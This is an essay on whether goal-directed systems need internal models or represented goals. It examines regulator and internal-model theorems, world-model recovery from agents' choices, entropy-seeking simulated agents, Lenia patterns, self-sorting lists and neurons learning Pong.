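When a frog's behaviour leaves its goal unclear, we can ask instead what the frog must contain to behave as it does. Several theorems appear to show that anything that reliably reaches a goal needs an **internal model**, a structure whose changes correspond to those of something outside the system and help to control it. If they are right, they seem to rule out goal-directed behaviour without any representation, but not without a represented goal, since a frog could have a model of its pond without representing what it wants there. Some of these theorems also prove much less than their titles suggest.

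### Two governors

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways of keeping a steam engine at a steady speed. A hypothetical computational governor would measure the speed of the flywheel and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to turn the throttle valve, turn it, and start again. It would need symbols for all these quantities. Watt's governor, which Nagel used as an example, does the same job with spinning arms linked to the valve, which closes as they swing out. The flywheel, arms and valve affect one another continuously rather than in separate steps.

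Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor represents nothing, and that thinking might be more like this governor than like a digital computer. He denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, even though the two rise and fall together, because they match only once the engine has settled. If the load suddenly drops, the flywheel speeds up before the arms have swung out, so for a moment the angle matches the old speed. He also thought the angle and the speed were too closely connected for "represents" to describe their relation, since each constantly determines the other.

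The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does stand for the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. This seems right, at least on an undemanding reading of "stands for". A thermometer still indicates a room's temperature even if it takes a minute to adjust. If someone holds the arms out by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows, just as they would if the engine were running too fast.

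Even if Bechtel is right that the arms of Watt's governor represent the engine's present speed, the governor fails the test for explicitly representing its goal. That test requires a separable part that stands for the speed the engine is supposed to have. The computational governor has one, a stored number that an engineer could change from 100 revolutions a minute to 120. In Watt's governor, the speed at which the engine settles depends on the arms, the linkage, the valve and the load together. Adjusting the linkage so that the valve is further closed at every arm angle makes the engine settle at a lower speed. We could say that the governor now has a new goal or that its arms now overstate the speed, and both descriptions fit the device equally well.

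### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to show that good regulation requires a model. They concluded that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their theorem, a system is in a state S, which varies at random with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy is average surprisal:

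H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

Suppose the weather is mild, cold or freezing, each a third of the time, and a house has three levels of heating. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees.

| Heating | Mild | Cold | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Medium | 23 | 20 | 17 |
| High | 26 | 23 | 20 |

A regulator that chooses low, medium and high heating for the three kinds of weather keeps the house at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. If it instead picks low or medium with equal probability in mild weather, the house is at 20 degrees five-sixths of the time and at 23 otherwise, and the entropy is 0.45 nats.

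The theorem is that the simplest regulators with the lowest possible outcome entropy choose their action as a function of the system's state, R = h(S). The proof considers a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, with different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common, so an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes in this way. It might still choose randomly between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state.

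They use "model" to mean only that such a function exists. In the example, the level of heating corresponds to the weather. But if the house were so well insulated that low heating kept it at 20 degrees in any weather, the best regulator would be a knob fixed on low. This would still satisfy the theorem, because the function can have the same output for every state. *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this point and suggests reading the theorem as a result about entropy rather than models.

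The theorem also assumes that the regulator responds directly to the state of the system, so it never has to work out what that state is. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, observes that a regulator that merely copied its input would therefore count as a model. The theorem also judges regulators by how low they keep the entropy of the outcome, which can be low even when the outcome is bad. A thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would score very well. A commenter on Wentworth's article imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only sometimes, so a regulator that tries produces varied outcomes, while one that does nothing gets dirty streets every time and therefore lower entropy. Wentworth replied that one can choose the variable so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising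 expected utility, but he agreed that the 1970 proof does not cover this construction.

Conant and Ashby were also mainly interested in regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance before it produces an error. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat after the blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and its blood temperature *rises* without falling first. They thought that correcting errors, as the household thermostat and Watt's governor do, was a primitive method because it needs an error to respond to. The theorem is meant to cover these devices too, but Conant and Ashby say that the modelling is weaker there.

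### When a regulator has to remember

Wentworth's repair starts by giving the regulator evidence X about the system's state instead of the state itself. The simplest regulator that maximises expected utility then responds only to the probabilities of the possible states given X. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this line of argument to partly random outcomes.

Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out the probabilities and then acted on them. But a table that maps evidence directly to actions would behave identically, so the regulator need not contain a model. Wentworth therefore considers a regulator that receives X but keeps only a summary of it, M. Later it receives further information Y, which determines what decision it faces, and it has to choose using only M and Y.

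Suppose the woman who wants milk hears in the morning from one neighbour that the shop's lights were on, or from another that someone left the shop with a full bag. Either report makes it 90 per cent likely that the shop is open. On other days a vaguer report makes it 60 per cent likely. Milk is worth 10 to her, and in the evening she learns the discomfort of the walk, measured on the same scale, which depends on the rain. If the discomfort is always 5, she should go after any of these reports, so she need only remember "go". If it might be 7, she should go when the probability is 0.9, since 0.9 × 10 is more than 7, but not when it is 0.6. If it could be anything from 0 to 10, she has to remember the probability itself, but not which neighbour she spoke to.

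Wentworth proves that M must correspond exactly to the Bayesian probabilities if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- The information arrives in stages, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- The regulator stores as little as it can without making its decisions worse.
- The later decisions vary enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, there is some decision on which they disagree.

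This is a much better argument than the original, because M is inside the regulator and the conditions explain why it has to be there. But the conditions are demanding. Real animals don't meet them, because they make mistakes and remember useless things, and neither does Watt's governor, because it faces the same decision all the time. The walker's M also concerns only whether the shop is open, so altering it would send her out on the wrong evening but would not make her want stamps.

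### The internal model principle

Control theory has a related result that applies more directly to correcting errors. The heating in the house pulls the temperature back with strength k = 0.5. If a steady draught cools the house by 0.1 degrees an hour, the temperature settles 0.2 degrees below the setting, because the heating produces extra heat only while there is an error. Watt's governor has the same fault, so the engine runs slightly slow under a heavy load.

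Engineers remove the error by adding a quantity u that accumulates it:

dx/dt = −k(x − m) − d + u

du/dt = −g(x − m)

Here x is the temperature, m is the setting, d is the cooling from the draught and g is a positive number. While the house is too cold, u grows and adds heat. The system can be at rest only when x = m and u = d. The error is then zero, but u stays at 0.1, which exactly cancels the draught. If the draught rose and fell every day, a constant u would not cancel it, and the controller would need a part that rose and fell with the same period.

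In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved what they called the **internal model principle** for linear systems. Roughly, if a controller eliminates the error caused by a class of disturbances, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. Biologists have since used the principle to study how organisms, including bacteria, adapt to changes around them.

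A later version, due to Hepburn and Wonham, is not limited to linear systems. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* restates it for systems that change in steps, with four assumptions:

1. The whole consists of an environment, a controller and the thing the controller regulates, which engineers call the plant. Nothing affects the environment from outside.
2. From any starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
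3. Once it is there, the controller's changes no longer depend on its input.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment occurs with only one state of the whole.

It follows that some map from environment states to controller states gives the same controller state whether we let the environment change and then apply the map, or apply the map first and then let the controller change. Intuitively, when the temperature stays exactly right, the sensor reading never varies, so a controller that must keep changing its output has to generate the timing of those changes itself.

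Suppose a bakery oven next door warms a house on the same schedule every twelve hours, and the controller cancels this heat using a clock with twelve positions. The clock is at 3 at three in the morning and three in the afternoon, and at 4 an hour later. The map from the 24 hours of the day to the 12 positions satisfies the condition, so the controller models the day. But a controller with only one state would satisfy the condition for any environment, because every state of the environment would map to that one state both before and after the change.

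Baltieri and his co-authors doubt the third and fourth assumptions. A controller that only has to keep a draughty house within a degree of the setting must go on responding to its sensor, which violates the third. They find the fourth hard to justify. They prove that the first three imply that the controller models the *whole* system, including the plant and the controller itself, but not that it models the environment alone.

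They also connect this kind of model with a version of Bayesian belief that distinguishes only what is possible from what is not. When the clock is at 3, an observer can attribute to it the belief that the time is 3 a.m. or 3 p.m. After one step, the belief becomes 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. The beliefs for different positions never overlap, and observations never change them. To make the interpretation consistent, the observer has to suppose that the clock is in a world where 3 a.m. might be followed by 4 p.m.

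It is less clear that the model is *internal*. The map from hours to clock positions is a relation that an engineer finds by comparing two systems, not a removable part of the controller. In the heated house, by contrast, u is a real quantity in the controller that comes to match the draught. Resetting u to zero would make the house cold for a while, but the house would return to the same temperature unless someone also changed m.

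### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that perform tasks apparently without a model. These machines seem to contradict the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci) proves a version that covers every regulator but relies on an observer to interpret the regulator as having a model.

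The observer chooses a *good set* of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if this set contains a *regulating set*, a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once inside. Suppose a house warms by a degree an hour when the heating is on and cools by a degree an hour when it is off. After each change, a thermostat switches the heating on if the temperature is below 20 and off otherwise. If the good set is all states with temperatures from 18 to 22, then "on at 19" and "off at 20" form a regulating set, because the system alternates between them for ever.

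To get beliefs from this set, the observer lists the temperatures that go with each state of the thermostat. When the heating is on, the observer attributes to the thermostat the certain belief that the house is at 19 degrees. An hour of heating should bring the house to 20, the temperature that goes with "off". Virgo and his co-authors prove more generally that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met. An agent may also forget, so a new belief can be less precise than the evidence allows.

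The theorem applies even if the good set concerns only the agent, such as a range of body temperatures. An organism that regulates itself can therefore be said to have a model of its surroundings. But the beliefs depend on which regulating set is chosen. The largest one in the example allows any temperature from 18 to 21 degrees when the heating is on and any from 19 to 22 when it is off. With that set, the same thermostat no longer believes that the house is at 19 degrees, only that it is between 18 and 21.

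Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop holding a door open has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, however complicated that belief is. A detective who eliminates suspects after each interview has beliefs that depend on what she has learned. Both satisfy the theorem, and most organisms are probably somewhere between them. Virgo and his co-authors conclude that an engineer need not start by building a model, contrary to what Conant and Ashby thought.

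In this theorem, the observer supplies the model, the goal and the boundary between agent and environment. The system still limits what the observer can supply. If we reverse the thermostat's connection, the house leaves the range from 18 to 22 wherever it starts, so no regulating set exists and the interpretation fails. The theorem is therefore a useful account of when we can talk of beliefs, but it can't show that a regulator had to contain anything to succeed.

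### Recovering a world model from choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without internal representations. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues dispute this for agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a **world model** as an approximation of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state.

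They assume an environment with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees what state it is in. The agent receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions deterministically from that goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is zero for a perfect agent.

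To extract the model, we give the agent either-or goals and see which option it pursues. In a simplified example, a robot's gripper picks up a bolt with an unknown probability on each attempt. We ask the robot to make ten attempts and pick up either at most k bolts or more than k, first lighting a lamp to show which result it is going for. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of more than six bolts is 0.65 and the chance of more than seven is 0.38. A perfect robot therefore chooses "more" when k is 6 and "at most" when k is 7. We can estimate the probability as 7 in 10 from the point at which it switches, without looking inside the robot or seeing it pick up any bolts. If δ were 0.5, the robot could choose wrongly when k was 6 or 7, but not when it was 5 or 8, so we would know only that the probability was roughly between 0.6 and 0.8.

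Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07. With n = 10,001, it is about 0.007. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have accurate information about its world, even if it often fails. Rare events, however, are an exception. For P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times P, so the agent may know nothing about that event.

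The formula gives no limit when n is 1, and the authors prove separately that an agent can achieve immediate goals perfectly without a world model. They construct a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the probability is, so nobody could recover the probability from the policy.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts for the worst case, even though every agent violated the proof's assumption by failing completely at some goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, but the environment was very small. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, although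 *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a version without that restriction.

Unlike the beliefs in the observer's theorem, the recovered probabilities have to match the real ones. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's policy encodes the model, which is what "contain" in the title means, but they say explicitly that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table with an action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. One could calculate the gripper's probability from such a table, but no row or column would stand for it, and changing one entry would change one choice, not the agent's view of grippers in general. Researchers looking for a model in a machine's internal activity instead try to alter the supposed model and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

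### A model of the world is not a goal

A model in the system, a model that someone can recover from its behaviour and a representation of its goal can occur separately.

| System | Part that tracks the world | World model recoverable from choices | Part that represents the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | The arms, on Bechtel's view | No | None |
| Thermostat with a dial | The temperature sensor | No | The dial |
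| House with the accumulating term u | The sensor, and u for the draught | Only the size of the draught | The setting m |
| Weather-forecasting program | A simulated atmosphere | None, as it makes no choices | None for the weather |
| Enormous table of goals and actions | None | Yes | The goal it receives |

The last row applies to every agent in the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Each agent receives its goal as an input, so the theorem assumes a represented goal. The input is separable from the rest of the agent, the agent uses it to choose its actions, and changing it from "repair the machine" to "find the engineer" redirects the agent's behaviour. The extraction procedure depends on being able to change the goal, because it gives the same agent one goal after another.

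Suppose an engineer permanently fixed the robot's input at "repair the machine" and then removed everything that no longer affected its actions. The remaining system might be a set of reactions with no part that represented the repaired machine, much as the cheap thermostat's metal strip has no separate part for 20 degrees. The robot would still repair machines from many starting points, but it could no longer be given either-or goals, so the theorem would no longer imply that it contained a model of anything. The theorem likewise leaves open whether Watt's governor, or any organism whose goals are built into how it works, needs a world model. It does not address whether any of these systems needs to represent a goal.

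## Simulations and experiments without a stated goal

If theory leaves open whether a system needs to represent its goal, researchers can build a system without a stated goal and see what it does. They have done this with simulated machines and animals, sorting programs and living neurons. Some of these systems find food or hit a ball, although nobody specified either as a goal. But people wrote the rules, arranged the surroundings and chose what to measure, and the goal may have entered through those choices.

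### A force towards open futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are possible:

F = T ∇S(X, τ)

X is the system's present state. S is its **causal path entropy**, a physical constant times the average surprisal of the paths the system might take from X over the next τ seconds. The force points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T scales its strength.

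Suppose a walker on a row of five squares steps left or right at random, except at the ends, where it can only step inwards. Over two steps, the path entropy is 0.69 from an end square, 1.04 from the square next to it and 1.39 from the middle, so the force pushes the walker towards the middle. Over one step, the entropy is 0.69 from each of the three inner squares, so moving inwards from the square next to an end would not increase it. In a simulation by Wissner-Gross and Freer, the force similarly pushed a particle to the centre of a box.

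Their best-known case is a cart with a hinged pole that starts out hanging down. The force acts only on the cart, but the cart swings the pole up and keeps it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that swinging the pole from upright to any other angle takes little energy, so more futures are reachable from that position. In two further simulations, a disc knocked a smaller disc into a tube to free a third, and two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object closer. All four results required a strong force and a long horizon. For the pole, τ had to be longer than the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

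The upright position is not explicitly represented. The equation has no term for an upright pole, and there is no stored angle to change from 0 to 30 degrees so that the cart holds the pole at a slant. But Wissner-Gross and Freer did put a preference for open futures into the equation, and they also chose T, τ and which parts of each system to push.

The force also depends on paths that the system has not yet taken, most of which it never will. In the simulations, a computer program calculates these paths and applies the force, and a real cart would need something to do the same. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could sample many possible futures from a learned model of its world, but such an agent would contain a world model and a rule for scoring futures. Ordinary entropic forces require neither. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), which applies causal path entropy to whole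 populations, describes tiny particles called patchy colloids that assemble into ordered structures without explicit bonding forces. Their attraction results from how they move and crowd together, without any calculation of future paths.

Critics also dispute whether the equation produces the reported behaviour at all. *Comment* (2013) argues that if time passes in steps and the noise is equally strong in every state, the causal path entropy is the same from every state and the force is zero. Each step then adds the same uncertainty wherever the system starts. My row of squares avoids this only because a walker at an end has fewer moves. The comment allows that path entropy might explain the tube and string puzzles, but not the particle in the box or the pole. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, objects more mildly that the claim about maximising accessible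 futures is "only partially true". The pole is therefore a doubtful example of a goal emerging from physics, even setting aside what computes the futures.

### Staying alive in order to keep moving

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, make no claim to have found a physical force. They propose that agents act so as to keep their future actions and surroundings as varied as possible, which they call the **maximum occupancy principle**. The agent maximises

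V = E Σ γᵗ [αH(action) + βH(next state)]

where H is entropy, α and β are weights, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A dead agent has only one "action" left, which is to stay dead, so its V is zero.

The same objective can produce both wandering and a direct walk to food. If β is 0, α is 1 and every move has a predictable result, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV′), where V′ is the value of the state it leads to. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a hungry agent can step towards food, where V′ is 10, or towards certain starvation, where V′ is near 0. Under this policy, it steps towards food about 8,100 times as often as towards starvation. After it has eaten, several directions may have a V′ of about 10, and it chooses among them almost at random.

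One test used a grid of four rooms with some food in a corner of each. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and died when it ran out. It stored energy, visited all four rooms and headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source most of the time, and one that moved at random died early. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then made moves in one room unpredictable. Agents with a positive β were attracted to this room because its next states were more varied, but those that looked far enough ahead spent less time there because they could not reliably get food.

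In another test, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often led the cat round an obstacle, clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, and then ran to the food. A mouse rewarded for each step it survived went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. A simulated four-legged robot learned to stand, walk and sometimes jump. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave it an energy store and put food some distance away, it went directly to the food, then wandered about.

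In another cart-and-pole simulation, an agent that sought varied futures behaved very differently from the one Wissner-Gross and Freer reported. The agent "died" if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge, and within those limits it kept swinging the pole from side to side. An agent rewarded only for survival kept the pole nearly upright. Whether an agent that seeks varied futures holds the pole still or swings it therefore depends on how the researcher measures variety.

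Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not reward their agents for eating, but they did decide that movement would use up energy, that food would restore it and that an agent without energy could do nothing more. They say that these internal states and fatal states are critical for interesting behaviour. In open space without such limits, the principle produces only a random walk. One defence of the set-up is that real animals starve too, and that this is a fact about their bodies and not a desire for food. I think this is right, and that eating does emerge here as a means, but the end it serves is written into the objective.

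Changing the objective also changes the behaviour. In one simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The agent left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and nearly all the time when β was 1, because the pet's movements then counted towards the variety of future states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but its strength depends on the value they chose for β.

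As with the causal entropic force, something has to work out the possible futures. In the smaller simulations, an algorithm guesses V for every state and repeatedly improves the guesses until they settle, using a complete table of what each action leads to. For the robot, a neural network learns approximate values from experience. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that these agents' apparent goals come from taking the long-term future into account, which restrains their tendency to be as random as possible at each step. The agents therefore store an assessment of where eating leads, even though they have no explicit goal of eating.

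The principle's supporters present it as a rival to agents that minimise expected free energy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that when the environment is predictable and later steps are discounted, their version of such an agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for each living state and 0 for each dead one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) continues the comparison across three frameworks, partly on whether goal-directed action emerges in each without being explicitly encoded. It describes all three as combining, in fundamentally different ways, pressure to explore with pressure to stay within safe limits.

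### Patterns that get round obstacles

The agents described so far have a boundary, a set of actions and an objective from the start. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) starts without any of these. It uses Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which each cell's value changes according to the values around it. Some rules and starting patterns produce a compact blob that moves across the grid by growing at the front and dying away at the back. The blob has no central part that makes decisions, and it can detect an obstacle only when the obstacle deforms it.

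Most known moving patterns in Lenia are fragile, so Hamon and colleagues used a program to search for robust ones. The program picks a target position on the grid, runs a rule for 50 steps and measures the difference between the final pattern and a disc at the target. It then adjusts the rule and the starting pattern to reduce that difference. Once the patterns can reach nearby targets, the program picks more distant ones, including some among randomly placed obstacles.

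The search therefore has an explicit goal, a pair of coordinates that someone could change, but the finished blob does not. Its cells follow the same local rule wherever the target was, and if an obstacle turns the blob aside, nothing in the rule directs it back towards those coordinates. The search leaves the blob able to keep moving and to recover its shape.

Hamon and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept 1,600 sets of rules and starting patterns. Of these, 486 produced moving blobs, and 261 of the blobs survived more than 95 per cent of basic obstacle tests. They also used the same amount of computation to try 117,000 random sets. Only 30 produced moving blobs, but 20 of these passed the obstacle test.

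Nobody had selected the rules of those 20 blobs for reaching a target, yet the blobs could still get past obstacles. So a target is not necessary for producing such a blob, although the search found 13 times as many with a target, and those were faster. When Hamon and colleagues left obstacles out of the search, the blobs it found were less robust.

They then tested the ten best blobs on disturbances that the search had not included. A blob counted as surviving if a single coherent blob still existed at the end of the test. The blobs almost always survived among as many as 48 obstacles, and always survived when the cells updated at irregular times instead of together. Strong noise destroyed them, and fast-moving obstacles destroyed some. These results are good evidence that the blobs' form persists, but they do not show that a blob is trying to get anywhere.

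Kenton and colleagues counted the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, and one might likewise count the blob together with the search that produced it. The 20 blobs from the random trials make this less attractive, since they behave in much the same way but did not come from a search for targets. An observer could not tell from a blob's behaviour alone whether its rule came from such a search.

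### Numbers that sort themselves

A single program with access to the whole list usually sorts the numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) instead treated each number as a cell that follows its own rule. They wanted a simple model of how organs arrange themselves in a developing body, with no hidden mechanism that could explain the result. In their version of bubble sort, each cell has access only to its two neighbours' numbers. It swaps places with the left one if that number is larger, or with the right one if that number is smaller.

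They ran these rules on lists of 100 numbers and "froze" some cells so that those cells could no longer start a move. Bubble sort finished with an average of 2.64 cells out of order when three cells were frozen but others could still push them, and 5.37 when nothing could move the three frozen cells. All the distributed versions made fewer errors than the conventional ones.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists show **delayed gratification**, meaning that they temporarily move away from a goal in order to make a larger gain later. They score how well sorted a list is by the share of cells that are larger than the cell on their left. When this score falls and then rises, delayed gratification is

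D = (rise − fall) / fall

A fall of 2 points followed by a rise of 3 gives 0.5. A random walker would also sometimes go backwards, so they checked whether D increased with more obstacles.

| Frozen cells | Average D, bubble sort | Average D, insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

A third method, selection sort, showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the first two methods backtrack in response to damage rather than at random. They find this remarkable because no cell checks whether the list is becoming better sorted.

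But a list can appear to backtrack without any cell making a backward move. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two cells are larger than the one on their left. Bubble sort might first swap 4 and 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which leaves only one such cell. It then swaps 2 and 1, and finally 4 and 3, which sorts the list. The score falls by one and then rises by two, so D is 1. If we instead count all the pairs of numbers in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the count falls from three to two to one to zero, so every swap brings the list closer to being sorted.

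The same is true of any list under this rule, because a cell swaps only with a neighbour that is on the wrong side of it. Zhang and colleagues say that a strategy that only ever reduces its error cannot show delayed gratification. If error is measured as the number of wrongly ordered pairs, bubble sort is such a strategy, with or without frozen cells. Damage does raise their score, D, but this does not show that the list gives up a present gain for a later one.

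The rules also come close to specifying a sorted list as the goal. No bubble-sort cell contains a description of the sorted list, but each has an instruction to keep smaller numbers on its left, and reversing that instruction in every cell reverses the final order. In selection sort, each cell even has an "ideal target position", which is close to an explicit representation of where it should go. Zhang and colleagues themselves refer to the goals that the algorithms specify. When they mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards, the lists stopped changing before they were fully sorted in either direction.

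Cells following the same method tend to cluster when methods are mixed, which is a better candidate for behaviour nobody specified. In lists that mixed bubble and selection sort, the share of cells next to one of their own kind peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two kinds had different labels but followed the same rule. No cell can detect another's method. The clusters probably form because selection-sort cells reach their places sooner and are together until the slower cells catch up. To count as goal-directed, the clusters would at least have to re-form after someone scattered them. If they form only because some cells are faster, they seem more like a side effect.

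### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew layers of roughly a million mouse or human neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another part moved it down.

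When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of stimulation. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers chose this feedback because of the free energy principle. If neurons act to make their inputs less surprising, they should learn to avoid whatever leads to unpredictable stimulation.

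The study compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions, including controls. Rallies became longer for mouse cultures (t = 6.15, 101 sessions) and human cultures (t = 10.44, 138 sessions). They did not become longer when the array contained no cells, when the cells received no information about the ball, or when random noise in a computer moved the paddle. Kidney cells, which lack the electrical activity of neurons, did not learn either. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the others without doing better, so extra movement does not explain the improvement.

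If the t values come from comparisons within each session, they correspond to improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which are moderate to large. But the hundreds of sessions are not independent, because they came from only 9 mouse and 11 human cultures. The human cultures also began worse than most of the controls, which accounts for part of their improvement, although they finished ahead.

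A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback.

| Condition | After a miss | Did rallies become longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a restart | Yes (t = 7.48) |
| Silent | No stimulation for the same time, then a restart | Not significantly |
| No feedback | The ball bounces and play continues | No |

Later in the session, cultures in the silent condition still did better than those without feedback. So information about the ball's position was not enough, and the consequences of a miss made a difference. Even in the conditions where learning occurred, the cultures did not reliably improve from one day to the next and seemed to relearn the game in each session.

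It is less clear that the cultures were avoiding surprise. As a rough indicator of surprise, Kagan and colleagues measured how disordered the neurons' activity was. The activity became more disordered after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but even more so after silence, which led to less learning. They accept that minimising average surprise may be too simple an explanation and call the results supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a more mechanical possibility, that the regular burst after a hit strengthened recently active connections while the noise after a miss disrupted them. In that case, the burst would act much like a reward, and the neurons would not need to predict anything.

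On either explanation, the researchers created the link between playing well and receiving regular stimulation. If hits had led to noise and misses to the burst, the cultures should have learned to miss. Kagan and colleagues describe the behaviour as "externally defined". *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, notes that the team also fixed the sensory and motor areas in advance. The goal of hitting the ball is therefore built into the game, and the culture contributes a tendency to change its activity in response to feedback.

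Much of the published criticism concerns the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues used to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Most readers would take it to mean the ability to feel, which the experiment did not test. Replicating the experiment independently would be more useful than finding a better word. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compares cultures with artificial learning programs, but it uses the same DishBrain system, so it cannot show whether the effect would appear with different equipment.

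### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) simulated the Pong cultures in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* and used the results to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Three members of the team had also worked on the original experiment.

| Kind of behaviour | How the system chooses what to do | Suggested example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It responds without anticipating the consequences of its actions | A thermostat |
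| Sentient | It predicts what it would sense after each action and compares the results | Perhaps an insect |
| Intentional | It also excludes actions that lead away from a specified end state | Perhaps a mammal |

This classification is based on mechanism, so behaviour alone may not reveal which kind a system shows. For example, a program that looks up the best action in a table is reactive by definition, no matter how well it plays.

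The simulated culture received 30 inputs, one for each square of a small board, and started with no information about how they were related. One part of its model could move the paddle, but the model had no information about this. Whenever the paddle missed the ball, the simulation replaced all the inputs with random ones. Over 512 time steps, the culture learned that certain states led to unpredictable inputs. It favoured actions with low expected free energy. Because ambiguous results raise expected free energy, it avoided those states, which required hitting the ball.

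Friston and colleagues count this as sentient but not intentional, and suggest that the real cultures may be the same. The agent has no representation of hitting the ball, and if the random inputs had followed hits instead, it should have learned to dodge the ball. But the modellers gave it much else, including the objective, the capacity to plan and a model in which it controlled some changes. The simulation shows that these are enough to produce play of this kind, but not that the neurons in the dish had any of them.

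The same agent struggled on a harder board. Friston and colleagues then specified a set of intended states, those in which the paddle meets the ball, and had the agent work backwards from them. It marks every state that could lead to an intended state in one move, then every state that could lead to a marked state in one move, and so on until it has marked its present state. It can then rule out any move that does not bring it a step closer. In one of their mazes, the agent could find its way to a destination 12 steps away without examining every possible route. With this addition, the Pong agent mastered the harder board in less than three minutes of simulated play.

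The intended states explicitly represent a goal, because changing them changes where the agent goes. Friston and colleagues say that modellers usually set these preferences by hand, although a system could learn them. They also say that a baby could not act intentionally in their sense, because its model of the world's hidden states is not precise enough and it has no way to specify which of those states it intends.

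The comparison between the two Pong agents suggests that a represented goal makes distant outcomes easier to reach, because the agent can ignore most possible futures. It does not establish that a represented goal is necessary. The agent without one might have managed the harder board if it had planned further ahead, though this would have taken much more computation.

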